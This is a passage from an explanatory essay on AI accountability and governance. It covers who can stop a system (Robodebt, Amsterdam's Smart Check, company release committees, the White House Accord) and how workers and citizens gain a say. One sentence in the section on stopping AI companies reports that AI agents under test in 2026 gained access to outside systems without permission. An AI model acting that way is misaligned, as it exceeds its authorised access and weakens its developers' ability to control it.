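International law on autonomous weapons is at an earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. Advances Autonomous Weapons Rules Without Committing to a Treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

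Liu and Xu report that states broadly share the goal of meaningful human control but disagree about how to put it into practice, and that the United States has criticised the term as subjective. A rule that a person must approve every attack would be simpler to write, and an inspector could check that the operator has an approval button. But the rule would be met even if the operator had four seconds to decide and saw only an outline on her screen.

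Rules could limit in advance what kinds of target a weapon may attack, where it may operate and for how long. Commanders could apply these limits before a battle, when they have more time to think, but civilians may move into the area after the weapon's release. To meet the tracing condition, the rules would also have to specify who must understand the weapon before its release and what tests that person must have seen.

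## Who can refuse or stop a system, and who answers for it

A caseworker who overturns a wrong suspension helps only one household. If the tool itself is faulty, someone has to refuse it or switch it off, and few overseers have that power.

### Advising, auditing, delaying and stopping

Suppose four people in the invented city think its fraud tool is unsafe. A data scientist writes a memo advising the department head to drop the tool. An outside auditor examines it and publishes its error rates. The city's data-protection officer can hold back the next version for 30 days while she studies it. A commissioner can order the department to switch the tool off.

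These powers differ in what happens if the head of department disagrees. She can ignore the memo, respond to the audit with a press release, and install the new version on the 31st day. Only the commissioner has stop authority, because the commissioner's order keeps the tool off until someone with the authority to restart it does so.

The weaker powers are still useful. An audit may persuade the council to act, and a delay may give a court time to hear a case. But a strong power can be too drastic to use. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The commissioner would probably act sooner if she could halt just the suspensions and leave the rest of the tool running.

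### What a stop requires

Besides legal authority, the commissioner needs information about what the system does. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) reports that Los Angeles County tried out a risk score for child-welfare cases and dropped it because staff couldn't see how each variable affected a family's score. That was reason enough because the county was still deciding whether to adopt the system. A regulator that has to prove harm before it can stop a running system could not have stopped it on those grounds.

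The commissioner also has to be independent enough to refuse without losing her job or budget. Her independence depends more on who can dismiss her than on her title. At NASA, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could kill astronauts.

A stop also has to come in time. If the tool wrongly suspends payments to 10 households a day and the commissioner can act only through a panel that meets every 20 working days, up to 200 more households lose their payments after she spots the fault. An AI agent can cause harm in seconds, so the stop may have to be automatic. Stock exchanges, for example, automatically halt trading when prices fall past a preset level.

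The city then needs some other way to do the work. Indiana's automated welfare system wrongly denied thousands of people food stamps, health cover and other benefits, but a contract still tied the state to the supplier, and the two fought a long and expensive court battle. Michigan was in a better position. After its fraud-detection system wrongly accused people, a 2017 state law required staff to make fraud findings by hand, and they went back to doing so. A department that has let its experienced caseworkers go may find this much harder, which is one form of the Collingridge dilemma.

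Finally, switching off the tool prevents new errors but leaves the old ones in place. To correct those errors, the city needs a record of every household the tool affected and money to repay them. Some releases can't be reversed at all. Once a developer has published a model's weights, for example, it can't recall the copies the way a carmaker recalls cars.

### Three questions and four tests

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI should answer three questions in public:

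1. Which person on the inside has the power to refuse, and who is accountable for an approval?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object to it?
3. What will the organisation do once AI systems produce new ones too quickly for people to check?

An answer must also name a person with defined authority, give the date the arrangement began, and include a number that somebody else can measure. It must describe a stop that the organisation has used or has tested in front of independent observers, or state that neither has happened.

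"A cross-functional team keeps safety under constant review" fails all four. The invented city could pass by publishing a statement such as "Since 1 March, Maria Jensen, head of benefits, has been able to switch off the fraud tool without asking anyone. Staff have challenged 14 of her decisions about it, and she changed five. She last switched it off on 9 May, in a drill that the city auditor watched." The five changed decisions may be the most informative part, because they show that Jensen listened to her staff. A large number of stops would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that she is vigilant or that her department keeps buying bad software.

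Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Developers would also state in advance which checks must finish before the next step. The two figures can be a warning sign, but they don't measure safety, because a long review can still be a bad one.

Publication alone is not binding. Jensen's successor could quietly give up the drills, and a company could publish an excellent answer and release a dangerous model the next day. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and call publication a first step, to be followed by contracts and then laws. They admit that even a contract could fail when it matters most, since a company that would lose years of work by stopping might withdraw or move the work abroad. Three of the four disclose an interest in the idea because they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

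Naming one person may make her a scapegoat. A company could put a junior manager's name on decisions that the chief executive really makes. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the named person to be senior, and they want any later inquiry to judge how she decided rather than how things turned out. They also worry that people who fear blame will choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. These precautions are sensible, but an outsider can't easily check them. A simple test of whether the named person has real authority is to ask when she last refused something the chief executive wanted.

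### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Governments have refused and stopped automated systems. Redden and colleagues found 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned. Bans or moratoriums stopped 18 of them, mostly face recognition systems, before any known use. Three more ended during development, nine ended after a pilot, and 31 were already in use.

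Most cases had several causes, so the counts below add up to far more than 61.

| Reason for cancelling | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action, including local bans | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
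| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 |

The most common reason for stopping a system was that officials doubted it did its job, which suggests that a simple test of effectiveness can stop many bad systems. Outside pressure seems to matter more once a system is running. Of the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge. Eight of ten legal challenges succeeded, one was still pending, and in one the government gave up before the hearing. But lawsuits are slow, and people go on losing money while they wait.

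Redden and colleagues found their cases by asking experts and searching public sources. A department that quietly dropped a system after poor test results would probably not appear among them, so the study may exaggerate the role of journalists and campaigners. It also can't show how often public bodies stop bad systems, because nobody knows how many bad systems are still running.

Some of the refusals were careful. The German state of Baden-Württemberg spent four years testing a system for predicting burglaries, invited an outside evaluation and then decided against using the system. After critics raised concerns, a New Zealand minister dropped plans to predict which children were at risk of abuse.

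### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam stopped its own project, a model called Smart Check that was meant to pick out welfare applications worth investigating. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a higher share of cases. Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, which did not include gender or nationality. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

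The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 34.58% | 53.04% |
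| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. When the true rate of problem applications differs between groups, a model generally can't treat the groups equally on all of these measures, so the city had to choose which one to prioritize. It chose the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of baseless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off. The city's data scientists then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and most of that gap disappeared.

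From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias came back in the opposite direction: the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, though they were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. In late November the city shelved the model.

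Smart Check had committed supporters inside the city. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, believed that promising early results had vindicated the team's approach, according to the Pulitzer Center. But the city had told the public in the Dutch Algorithm Register that it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for Amsterdam's citizens. It had also chosen its measure of fairness and limited the pilot to three months. The city could therefore stop Smart Check without a lawsuit or an emergency if it was willing to act on the results.

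The model failed on efficiency as well as fairness, so the city faced an easier decision than if Smart Check had saved a lot of money while wrongly flagging more women. Journalists had also asked for the project's records in January 2023, before the pilot began, which may have made the city more cautious. Lighthouse Reports relied on the city to run the tests on applicants' data, though it saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures.

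### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, appeared to save money and continued despite years of warnings. It compared the income welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. Where the two didn't match, it could spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights and treat the average as what the person had actually earned in each one.

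Suppose a woman earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she correctly claims a benefit of 500 a fortnight. Her income over the year averages 1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit stops at an income of 1,000, the averaging makes it look as if she was never entitled to it, and she gets a bill for all 13 payments, or 6,500. She then has to prove that she doesn't owe the money, perhaps with payslips from years ago.

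The robodebt scheme raised 794,000 false debts against about 526,000 people and cost public revenue A$1.751 billion, according to the University of Sydney (2023). Two officials who could advise on the scheme but not stop it had doubts before it began. In 2014 an assistant director in the Department of Human Services objected that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. A director shared her doubts but felt under time pressure to push it forward, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023).

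The departments' lawyers had the information and might have been a stronger check, but they had too little independence. The Royal Commission, an official inquiry that reported in July 2023, found the in-house legal teams "compromised". In September 2017, when people were already questioning whether averaging was lawful, one team sought advice to justify it, according to Neilson (2023), in *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*.

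Outside the departments, a tribunal ruled against the scheme 220 times. It could cancel only the debt in front of it, and the 220 rulings cover at most about one debt in 3,600. The government neither changed the scheme nor appealed. An appeal would have gone first to a higher division of the tribunal, and the legal question could then have reached the Federal Court, where a loss for the government could have ended income averaging in every case. The scheme ended in 2020, only after that court had found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Some people had lost their homes, which refunds could not restore.

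Holding anyone to account took even longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate because it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. By June 2024 a separate inquiry had found that seven current or former public servants had breached their duties, with possible penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotion, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. After criticism, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) investigated all six and reported in March, more than ten years after the scheme began. It found that two had acted corruptly, but no prosecution followed, according to On Line Opinion's *Australia's anti-corruption commissions have gone too far*.

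### The responsibility gap

Robodebt relied on a simple division that any official could check by hand, so nobody could claim that the machine was beyond understanding. The philosopher Andreas Matthias was concerned with machines for which that claim would be true. In 2004 he argued that they open a "responsibility gap". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
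2. A machine that learns follows rules that its makers didn't write and can't fully predict.
3. So for some of its actions, neither the maker nor the operator had enough control.
4. The machine can't bear responsibility itself.
5. So nobody can fairly be responsible for those actions.

The law doesn't always follow the first premise. In many places a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if she had no reason to expect one. That compensates the victim but doesn't settle Matthias's question of whether blaming someone would be just. The second premise has held up well. Many of today's models don't keep learning once they are in use, as Matthias imagined they would, but they are still hard to predict because training produced their rules.

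The third premise is weaker. Suppose tests show that the fraud tool wrongly suspends two in every 100 households it flags. Nobody can predict which families it will wrongly suspend, but an official who switches it on for 1,500 flagged claims a month is choosing about 30 wrongful suspensions, and she can answer for that. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the general point that "nothing reaches the world until a person decides". If nobody has measured the error rate, she can answer for deploying an untested system.

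This reply covers the risks she knew about or should have discovered. If the vendor hid bad test results, most of the blame moves to the vendor. If everyone tested carefully and the system still failed in a way no one could have foreseen, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as can happen with a new drug. Matthias's gap therefore exists but is narrower than he thought. AI agents may widen it because they choose many of their own steps, though somebody still decided how much freedom to give them.

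A more common problem is that responsibility spreads over so many people that each can blame another. The vendor defined fraud, an official set the threshold and a clerk signed the suspension. Robodebt shows that this can happen without machine learning. A record of who decided what, and who objected, would help more than a better theory of machines.

### Moral crumple zones

When nobody accepts blame for a failure, it often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

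One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Official accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but a light on their control panel had misled them. It showed only that the system had signaled a valve to close, and the valve was stuck open.

In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors decided that the company wasn't criminally liable but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received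 three years' probation.

The operator was at fault, so a person in a moral crumple zone need not be innocent. The arrangement is unfair because so little of the blame reaches the people who designed her job and the car. It also makes another accident more likely, because punishing her leaves the brakes switched off.

The reviewers who have only a few seconds for each decision often miss errors as a result, and they could easily end up taking the blame too. An organisation that puts a reviewer's name on every decision seems to pass Rosenbacke and colleagues' first test, but it is also setting that reviewer up to be blamed. The person named on a record should be someone who had power over what went wrong. A clerk might fairly answer for ignoring a payslip in the file, but whoever set her quota of 75 files a day should answer for that quota.

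### Who can stop an AI company

Companies that build the most advanced models sometimes refuse to release them. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public use over safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). But the company was deciding about its own product and could have reversed the decision.

AI companies have given the power to refuse a release to different people. Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" had the final say on whether a model was safe enough to deploy. Both were executives of the company, which would profit from the release. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that a safety committee of its non-profit board could halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds allowed. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a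 professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

OpenAI's arrangement does fairly well on the four tests. It has a date and a named chair, though Rosenbacke and colleagues want a person rather than a committee to own each decision. But a company finds it harder to pressure several directors than one employee. A complete answer would also include the number of releases the committee has challenged, the number it has changed, and whether it has ever halted one or practised doing so.

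Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything. Some governments have that power whether or not a company describes it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market and fine it for refusing. The US government relies more on consent. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. The order can at most delay a release, and only if the company agrees.

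On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

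Under the Accord, auditors assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could therefore find that a weak control works as the company intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no testing method. Companies may also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The Accord gives auditors no power to delay or stop a release.

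The board committee has a stronger role, since it must ensure that the company fixes any problem the auditor finds. But the Accord doesn't require the company to fix the problem before it releases the model. The company also chooses the auditor, and presumably pays it and can replace it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would instead pay outside supervisors from a pooled fund and give them contractual power to halt certain actions.

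President Trump called the Accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it creates no new legal requirements. By contrast, Illinois now requires safety audits, and California has set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would include independent evaluation. The Accord could still be useful if auditors' reports give directors, legislators and courts information they now lack. Redden and colleagues' cases suggest that this happens, since reviews by bodies with no power to stop a system sometimes led others to cancel it.

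Power over releases also doesn't cover what an unreleased model can do. In 2026, AI agents under test at several companies gained access to outside systems without permission. The Accord's controls apply during training as well as deployment, so an auditor could examine models that only the company's staff use. An auditor who concluded that one of these models was too dangerous to run could tell the board committee and, if the auditor's contract allowed, the public, but the company would still decide whether to switch the model off.

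## How workers, residents and citizens can have a say

Most people affected by an AI system do not hold a post, such as auditor, commissioner or company director, that gives them some part in decisions about it. In the invented city, the 10,000 households on housing benefit and the caseworkers who handle their claims can influence the fraud tool only if somebody offers them a way to take part or they force the city to provide one.

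### From being told to being able to refuse

Participation can mean anything from receiving a leaflet to being able to block a decision. In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked the degrees of participation on an eight-rung ladder, partly to show how often officials called something participation when it gave people no power. Most arrangements for giving people a say over AI fall into five kinds.

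| Form of say | Example in the city | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The department writes to every claimant about the tool | What people know, and so what they can appeal against |
| Consultation | The department asks for comments on the threshold | The decision, if the comments persuade the department |
| Bargaining | The caseworkers' union demands six minutes for each file | Any term the department will trade for what the union can offer or withhold |
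| Voting | Residents vote on whether to renew the contract | The outcome, among the options on the ballot, if the result is binding |
| Veto | A claimants' panel must agree before the tool can suspend payments | Whether a proposal goes ahead, but not what replaces it |

These forms don't always rank in that order. A union that can stop work may get more by bargaining than residents get from a vote the council is free to ignore. A veto keeps things as they are, so it helps claimants most before the city buys the tool. Once the tool is running, a veto over changes could block repairs, and claimants would need someone with the power to halt the tool.

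### Why avoiding a product gives little influence

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people can respond to an organisation that serves them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Exit works reasonably well against a chatbot company. If 2,000 customers who pay 20 a month cancel, the company loses 40,000 a month and has a reason to find out why.

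But the fraud tool's customer is the city. If all 10,000 households deleted every AI product from their phones, the tool would still score their claims. They can escape it only by giving up the benefit. Someone refused a loan at one bank can try another, but gains little if both banks bought the same software. Even when a customer can leave, the company can't tell from her departure whether she objected to the price, the training data or a military contract.

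### Workers who explain decisions they didn't make

Employees often have even less room to avoid a system, because their employer chooses it and customers complain to them about it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in jobs where software scheduled work or made recommendations that staff were expected to follow. Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about 90 minutes and included a demonstration of the system. One researcher sorted what people said under 102 headings, and a second independently sorted part of the material. Their agreement was high, at 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

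The doctors in the study still made the final decision, but software approved or refused the bankers' loans, and the bankers had to tell customers the decision and explain it. One loan officer described being unable to tell two friends in very similar situations why only one of them got a loan. Two branch managers recalled applicants who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or trouble with medical insurance, but the software gave the managers little opportunity to take that into account.

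Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers answer for outcomes they had little or no power to decide. It is an everyday version of the moral crumple zone. A fuller explanation on the banker's screen would make the conversation easier and let him tell the customer what to change before reapplying, but it wouldn't give either of them any influence over the lending rules.

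A crew member at a multinational chain where software assigned the work wondered why one colleague was always at the bar, and suspected that the system was ranking people by speed. Nobody would file a complaint about one morning's assignment, and any unfairness would lie in a pattern over months that no single worker could see. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend ways for staff to inspect and challenge such patterns together.

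Sixteen people recruited through university mailing lists and workplace flyers are enough to show that this happens, but not how common it is. They also show that an employer can cause it unintentionally, by installing software to save time and leaving staff to deal with the consequences.

### What Hollywood writers won by bargaining

Film and television writers had a union and could stop work together. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike on 2 May 2023 and reached a tentative deal with the studios on 24 September, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. According to the WGA's (2023) summary of the contract, a company can't require writers to use AI and must tell them if any material it gives them is AI-generated. Writers may use AI if the company consents.

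The contract also affects pay. Suppose a studio pays 100,000 for an original screenplay and 40,000 for a rewrite. Without the contract, it could save 60,000 by generating a draft with AI and hiring a writer to fix it. WGA's *Know Your Rights* (2026) explains that a writer given an AI-generated script counts as its first writer under the contract. The studio may still generate the draft, but it must pay her the full 100,000.

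The two sides didn't settle whether studios could use scripts to train AI. The guild only reserved its right to argue that the contract or the law already forbade it. The 2026 contract goes a little further by requiring a company to notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts for training and, on request, to meet to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any" (WGA, 2026). It gives writers no veto over training, and the studios refused the guild's demand for guaranteed payment, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026).

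The duty to give notice is also narrow, applying only when an unaffiliated company pays for the scripts and uses them to train a commercial system open to the public. A studio that trained its own private model, or licensed scripts to a sister company, wouldn't have to give notice. The guild could still ask about such plans at the meetings it can request at least twice a year.

The writers didn't get more partly because bargaining covers everything at once. Their health plan had lost $122 million in 2023 and 2024, and the new contract is expected to bring it $321 million, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026). In return for that money, union negotiators accepted a four-year term instead of the usual three, according to WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. Members could only accept or reject the whole package, and they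 may have to wait until 2030 to improve the AI terms, which is a long time in this field.

Claimants could hardly strike as the writers did, because they have no work to withhold from the city. Even people close to a union may not be covered by its contract. When the writers ratified their contract, the guild's own staff in Los Angeles had been on strike for two months over demands that included AI protections.

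### Voting on data centres

Residents can have a say by voting on local measures. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and favoured limits in 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 27 approved measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In the other 13, voters rejected proposals that would have helped such projects, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026).

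Some headlines, including The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026), exaggerated the result. Many measures only capped a data centre's size or paused construction for a few months. Trapnell (2026) notes in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that some questions in Illinois were advisory, so those votes were a form of consultation.

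Residents started more than half of the measures themselves, through citizens' petitions, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The article also cites a campaign group's estimate that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

The votes may not stop particular projects. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% of voters approved a ban on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, but the developer Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt one there. WCPO's *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions as Project Mila construction continues* (2026) reports that the city had issued a zoning certificate in December 2025, months before residents began collecting signatures, and that the company puts its investment at $42.3 million. Residents' lawyers told the city on 9 November to revoke the certificate. Prologis sued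 the city three days later, arguing that the new rule can't take away a right it already had.

It's fair for the company to rely on its permit, but the residents also have a fair point about timing, since people seldom organise against a building they haven't heard of. Their problem is a small-scale example of the Collingridge dilemma. A local government can also lose a dispute over its legal powers. Officials in Hill County, Texas, voted 3–2 in May for a one-year pause on data centres and dropped it after a developer sued, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center Construction* (2026). The county now has an approval procedure instead.

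Even a secure victory gives a town control only over the site, not over what the computers do. Trenton's voters had no say in whether the centre would read hospital scans or score benefit claims, and another site can do the same work. If every town in Ohio adopted Trenton's limit, a company could replace one 250-megawatt centre with ten of 25 megawatts. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts. It also reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expected to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that owners of existing centres may even profit, because they will face fewer new competitors and can charge higher rents.

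Most of the voters' complaints, though, were about electricity bills, water and noise. A vote about the site is a sensible way to deal with those, but a poor way to deal with surveillance or unfair lending.

### Asking the public what a model should do

A developer's published rules apply wherever people use the model, so a say in those rules could have much wider effects than a say over one building. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants used an online tool to propose 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, trained a small model on it, and called the method Collective Constitutional AI. The model performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's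 own principles and showed less bias on a test of nine kinds of social stereotype.

The experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The method favoured statements that people with otherwise different opinions could accept. This kept a narrow majority from imposing its views, but it left Anthropic to settle the most divisive questions itself.

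OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic currently consult outsiders but decide for themselves which suggestions to adopt, though OpenAI did explain in 2025 why it had turned some down.

### Treating an AI system as a voting rule

A company can say that it listened without anyone being able to check whether the input made a difference. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose a way to measure this. They use social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In their model an AI system is a function

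f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

where X is a request, Y is the system's response, and each P is what one person or group has said it wants from the responses. Most current systems have no place for the Ps, which Bachmann and colleagues compare to an extreme form of dictatorship.

Theorists judge voting rules by properties called axioms, some of which also apply to AI. Anonymity means that the system treats everyone's wishes alike. On its own it guarantees little, because a system that ignores everybody satisfies it. It may also be undesirable, because people with more at stake may deserve more weight. Participation means that nobody does worse by stating their wishes. A system fails this test if claimants ask for reminders because they often miss deadlines, and the fraud tool then treats their lateness as suspicious. Pareto efficiency means that the system never gives a response when another possible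 one would please somebody more and nobody less.

Since no large model will satisfy such axioms every time, Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting the failures. A tester could send the system 1,000 requests twice, once with the claimants' wishes included and once without. If the claimants preferred the response produced without their wishes in 30 cases, the system would violate participation 3% of the time. The figure would depend heavily on which requests the tester chose.

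They also want people to have a say at each stage of development, from whether to build a system to how it behaves in use. Different stages call for different voting methods. For a numerical limit, they suggest taking the median, the middle value. Suppose five groups propose maximum rates of wrongful suspensions of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 8%. The median is 2% and the average is 2.9%. If the last group exaggerates and proposes 50%, the average rises to 11.3%, but the median stays at 2%, so the group gains nothing by exaggerating.

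Bachmann and colleagues haven't yet tried the framework on a real system, and they leave open who counts as a stakeholder and how much weight each should have. They would let people settle the weights democratically too, perhaps through a council with expert advisers, though someone must first decide who sits on it. The company that controls the system chooses f and is not itself part of the model. An auditor could therefore use the axioms to show that a company ignores its public, but the axioms give the public no power to stop it.

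### A majority that goes in a circle

Even a city that wants to follow its residents' wishes may find that they have no single collective preference. Suppose it can afford only one use of its software: finding people who are missing out on benefits (A), prioritizing urgent claims (B) or flagging suspected fraud (C). Three groups, each with 100 people, rank these uses.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
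|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | A | B | C |
| Caseworkers | B | C | A |
| Taxpayers | C | A | B |

Claimants and taxpayers prefer A to B, so A beats B by 200 votes to 100. Claimants and caseworkers prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. But caseworkers and taxpayers prefer C to A, so C beats A. Whichever option the city chooses, two thirds of the voters prefer another one. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

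The city might hold two rounds, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. Because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the option that skips the first round always wins. An official who wants fraud flags (option C) can therefore get them without miscounting any votes by scheduling A against B first, and she can truthfully say that a majority chose the result.

Voters who anticipate this can stop the official. Claimants like C least, so they might vote for B in the first round even though they prefer A. B then wins that round and beats C in the second. But if the official expects everyone to vote strategically, she can still get C by holding back A instead of C. Voters would know that B would lose to A in the second round, so the first round would really be a choice between A and C. Most of them prefer C to A, so C would win.

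Circles like this are probably uncommon. If a large number of people ranked three options at random, a circle would appear about 9% of the time, and real opinions usually have more structure. In this example, no fair rule can pick a winner except by chance, because each option has one first, one second and one third place. The city could draw the order of voting by lot, which would at least take the decision away from the official. Even without a circle, there is a wider risk that whoever writes the list will leave option A off it.

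### Who takes part, and who is missing

A duty to respond makes it more awkward for officials to listen politely and then do what they had already planned, as many people expect them to. When Ireland's parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly in 2016, it required the government to respond to every recommendation and, if it accepted one that needed a referendum, to say when it expected to hold the vote. The assembly's 99 members, chosen at random to reflect the population, recommended ending the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and voters agreed by about two to one in 2018. The invented city could promise to accept or reject each proposal publicly within 60 days and to give reasons for any rejection. It might still reject them all, but a journalist could count the rejections and ask about the reasons.

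Taking part also requires time. Members of the actors' union approved its 2026 contract, which covers AI-generated performers, with over 90% of the vote, but only about 19% of eligible members voted, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026). A claimant might lose a shift to attend a weekday hearing on the fraud tool, while the vendor's staff would attend as part of their job.

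Random selection reduces this imbalance. If 15% of the city's households speak little English, a panel of 100 drawn by lot will include about 15 people from them, while an open hearing may attract none. Many of those invited will decline, so organisers usually adjust the draw to keep the panel balanced, and they can pay members and hire interpreters. Members also need to hear from experts, and whoever picks the experts can steer the panel, so the panel should be able to call its own. Some decisions require less expertise than others. For example, a claimant can say how many wrongful suspensions are too many without understanding how the model was trained.

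Local control also lets a town refuse a data centre that people elsewhere need. President Trump has said that communities which reject data centres will end up "backwards and poor", according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). That warning is mostly about the town's own interests, which its voters are entitled to judge. A harder problem arises if 100 towns all want ten centres to exist somewhere, but each votes no and none gets built. A state could offer host towns lower electricity bills until ten of them agreed. It could also set minimum standards for noise and water everywhere, because developers may otherwise move to places where residents are poorer or less organised. Mother Jones reports that data centres already tend to be in communities of colour.

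People abroad are the easiest to leave out. Americans wrote the principles in the 2023 experiment, but people in many countries use Claude. A lottery among everyone in the world would give Americans about four seats in 100. In 2021, a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lot made recommendations to the UN climate talks, but no government had to answer them. A developer could commit to answering a similar assembly's recommendations on its own model's rules. Without that commitment, people abroad depend mainly on their own governments, and a company is much more likely to change its model for the European Union than for a small country whose market it could leave without losing much revenue.

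## How reliance on AI can weaken human agency

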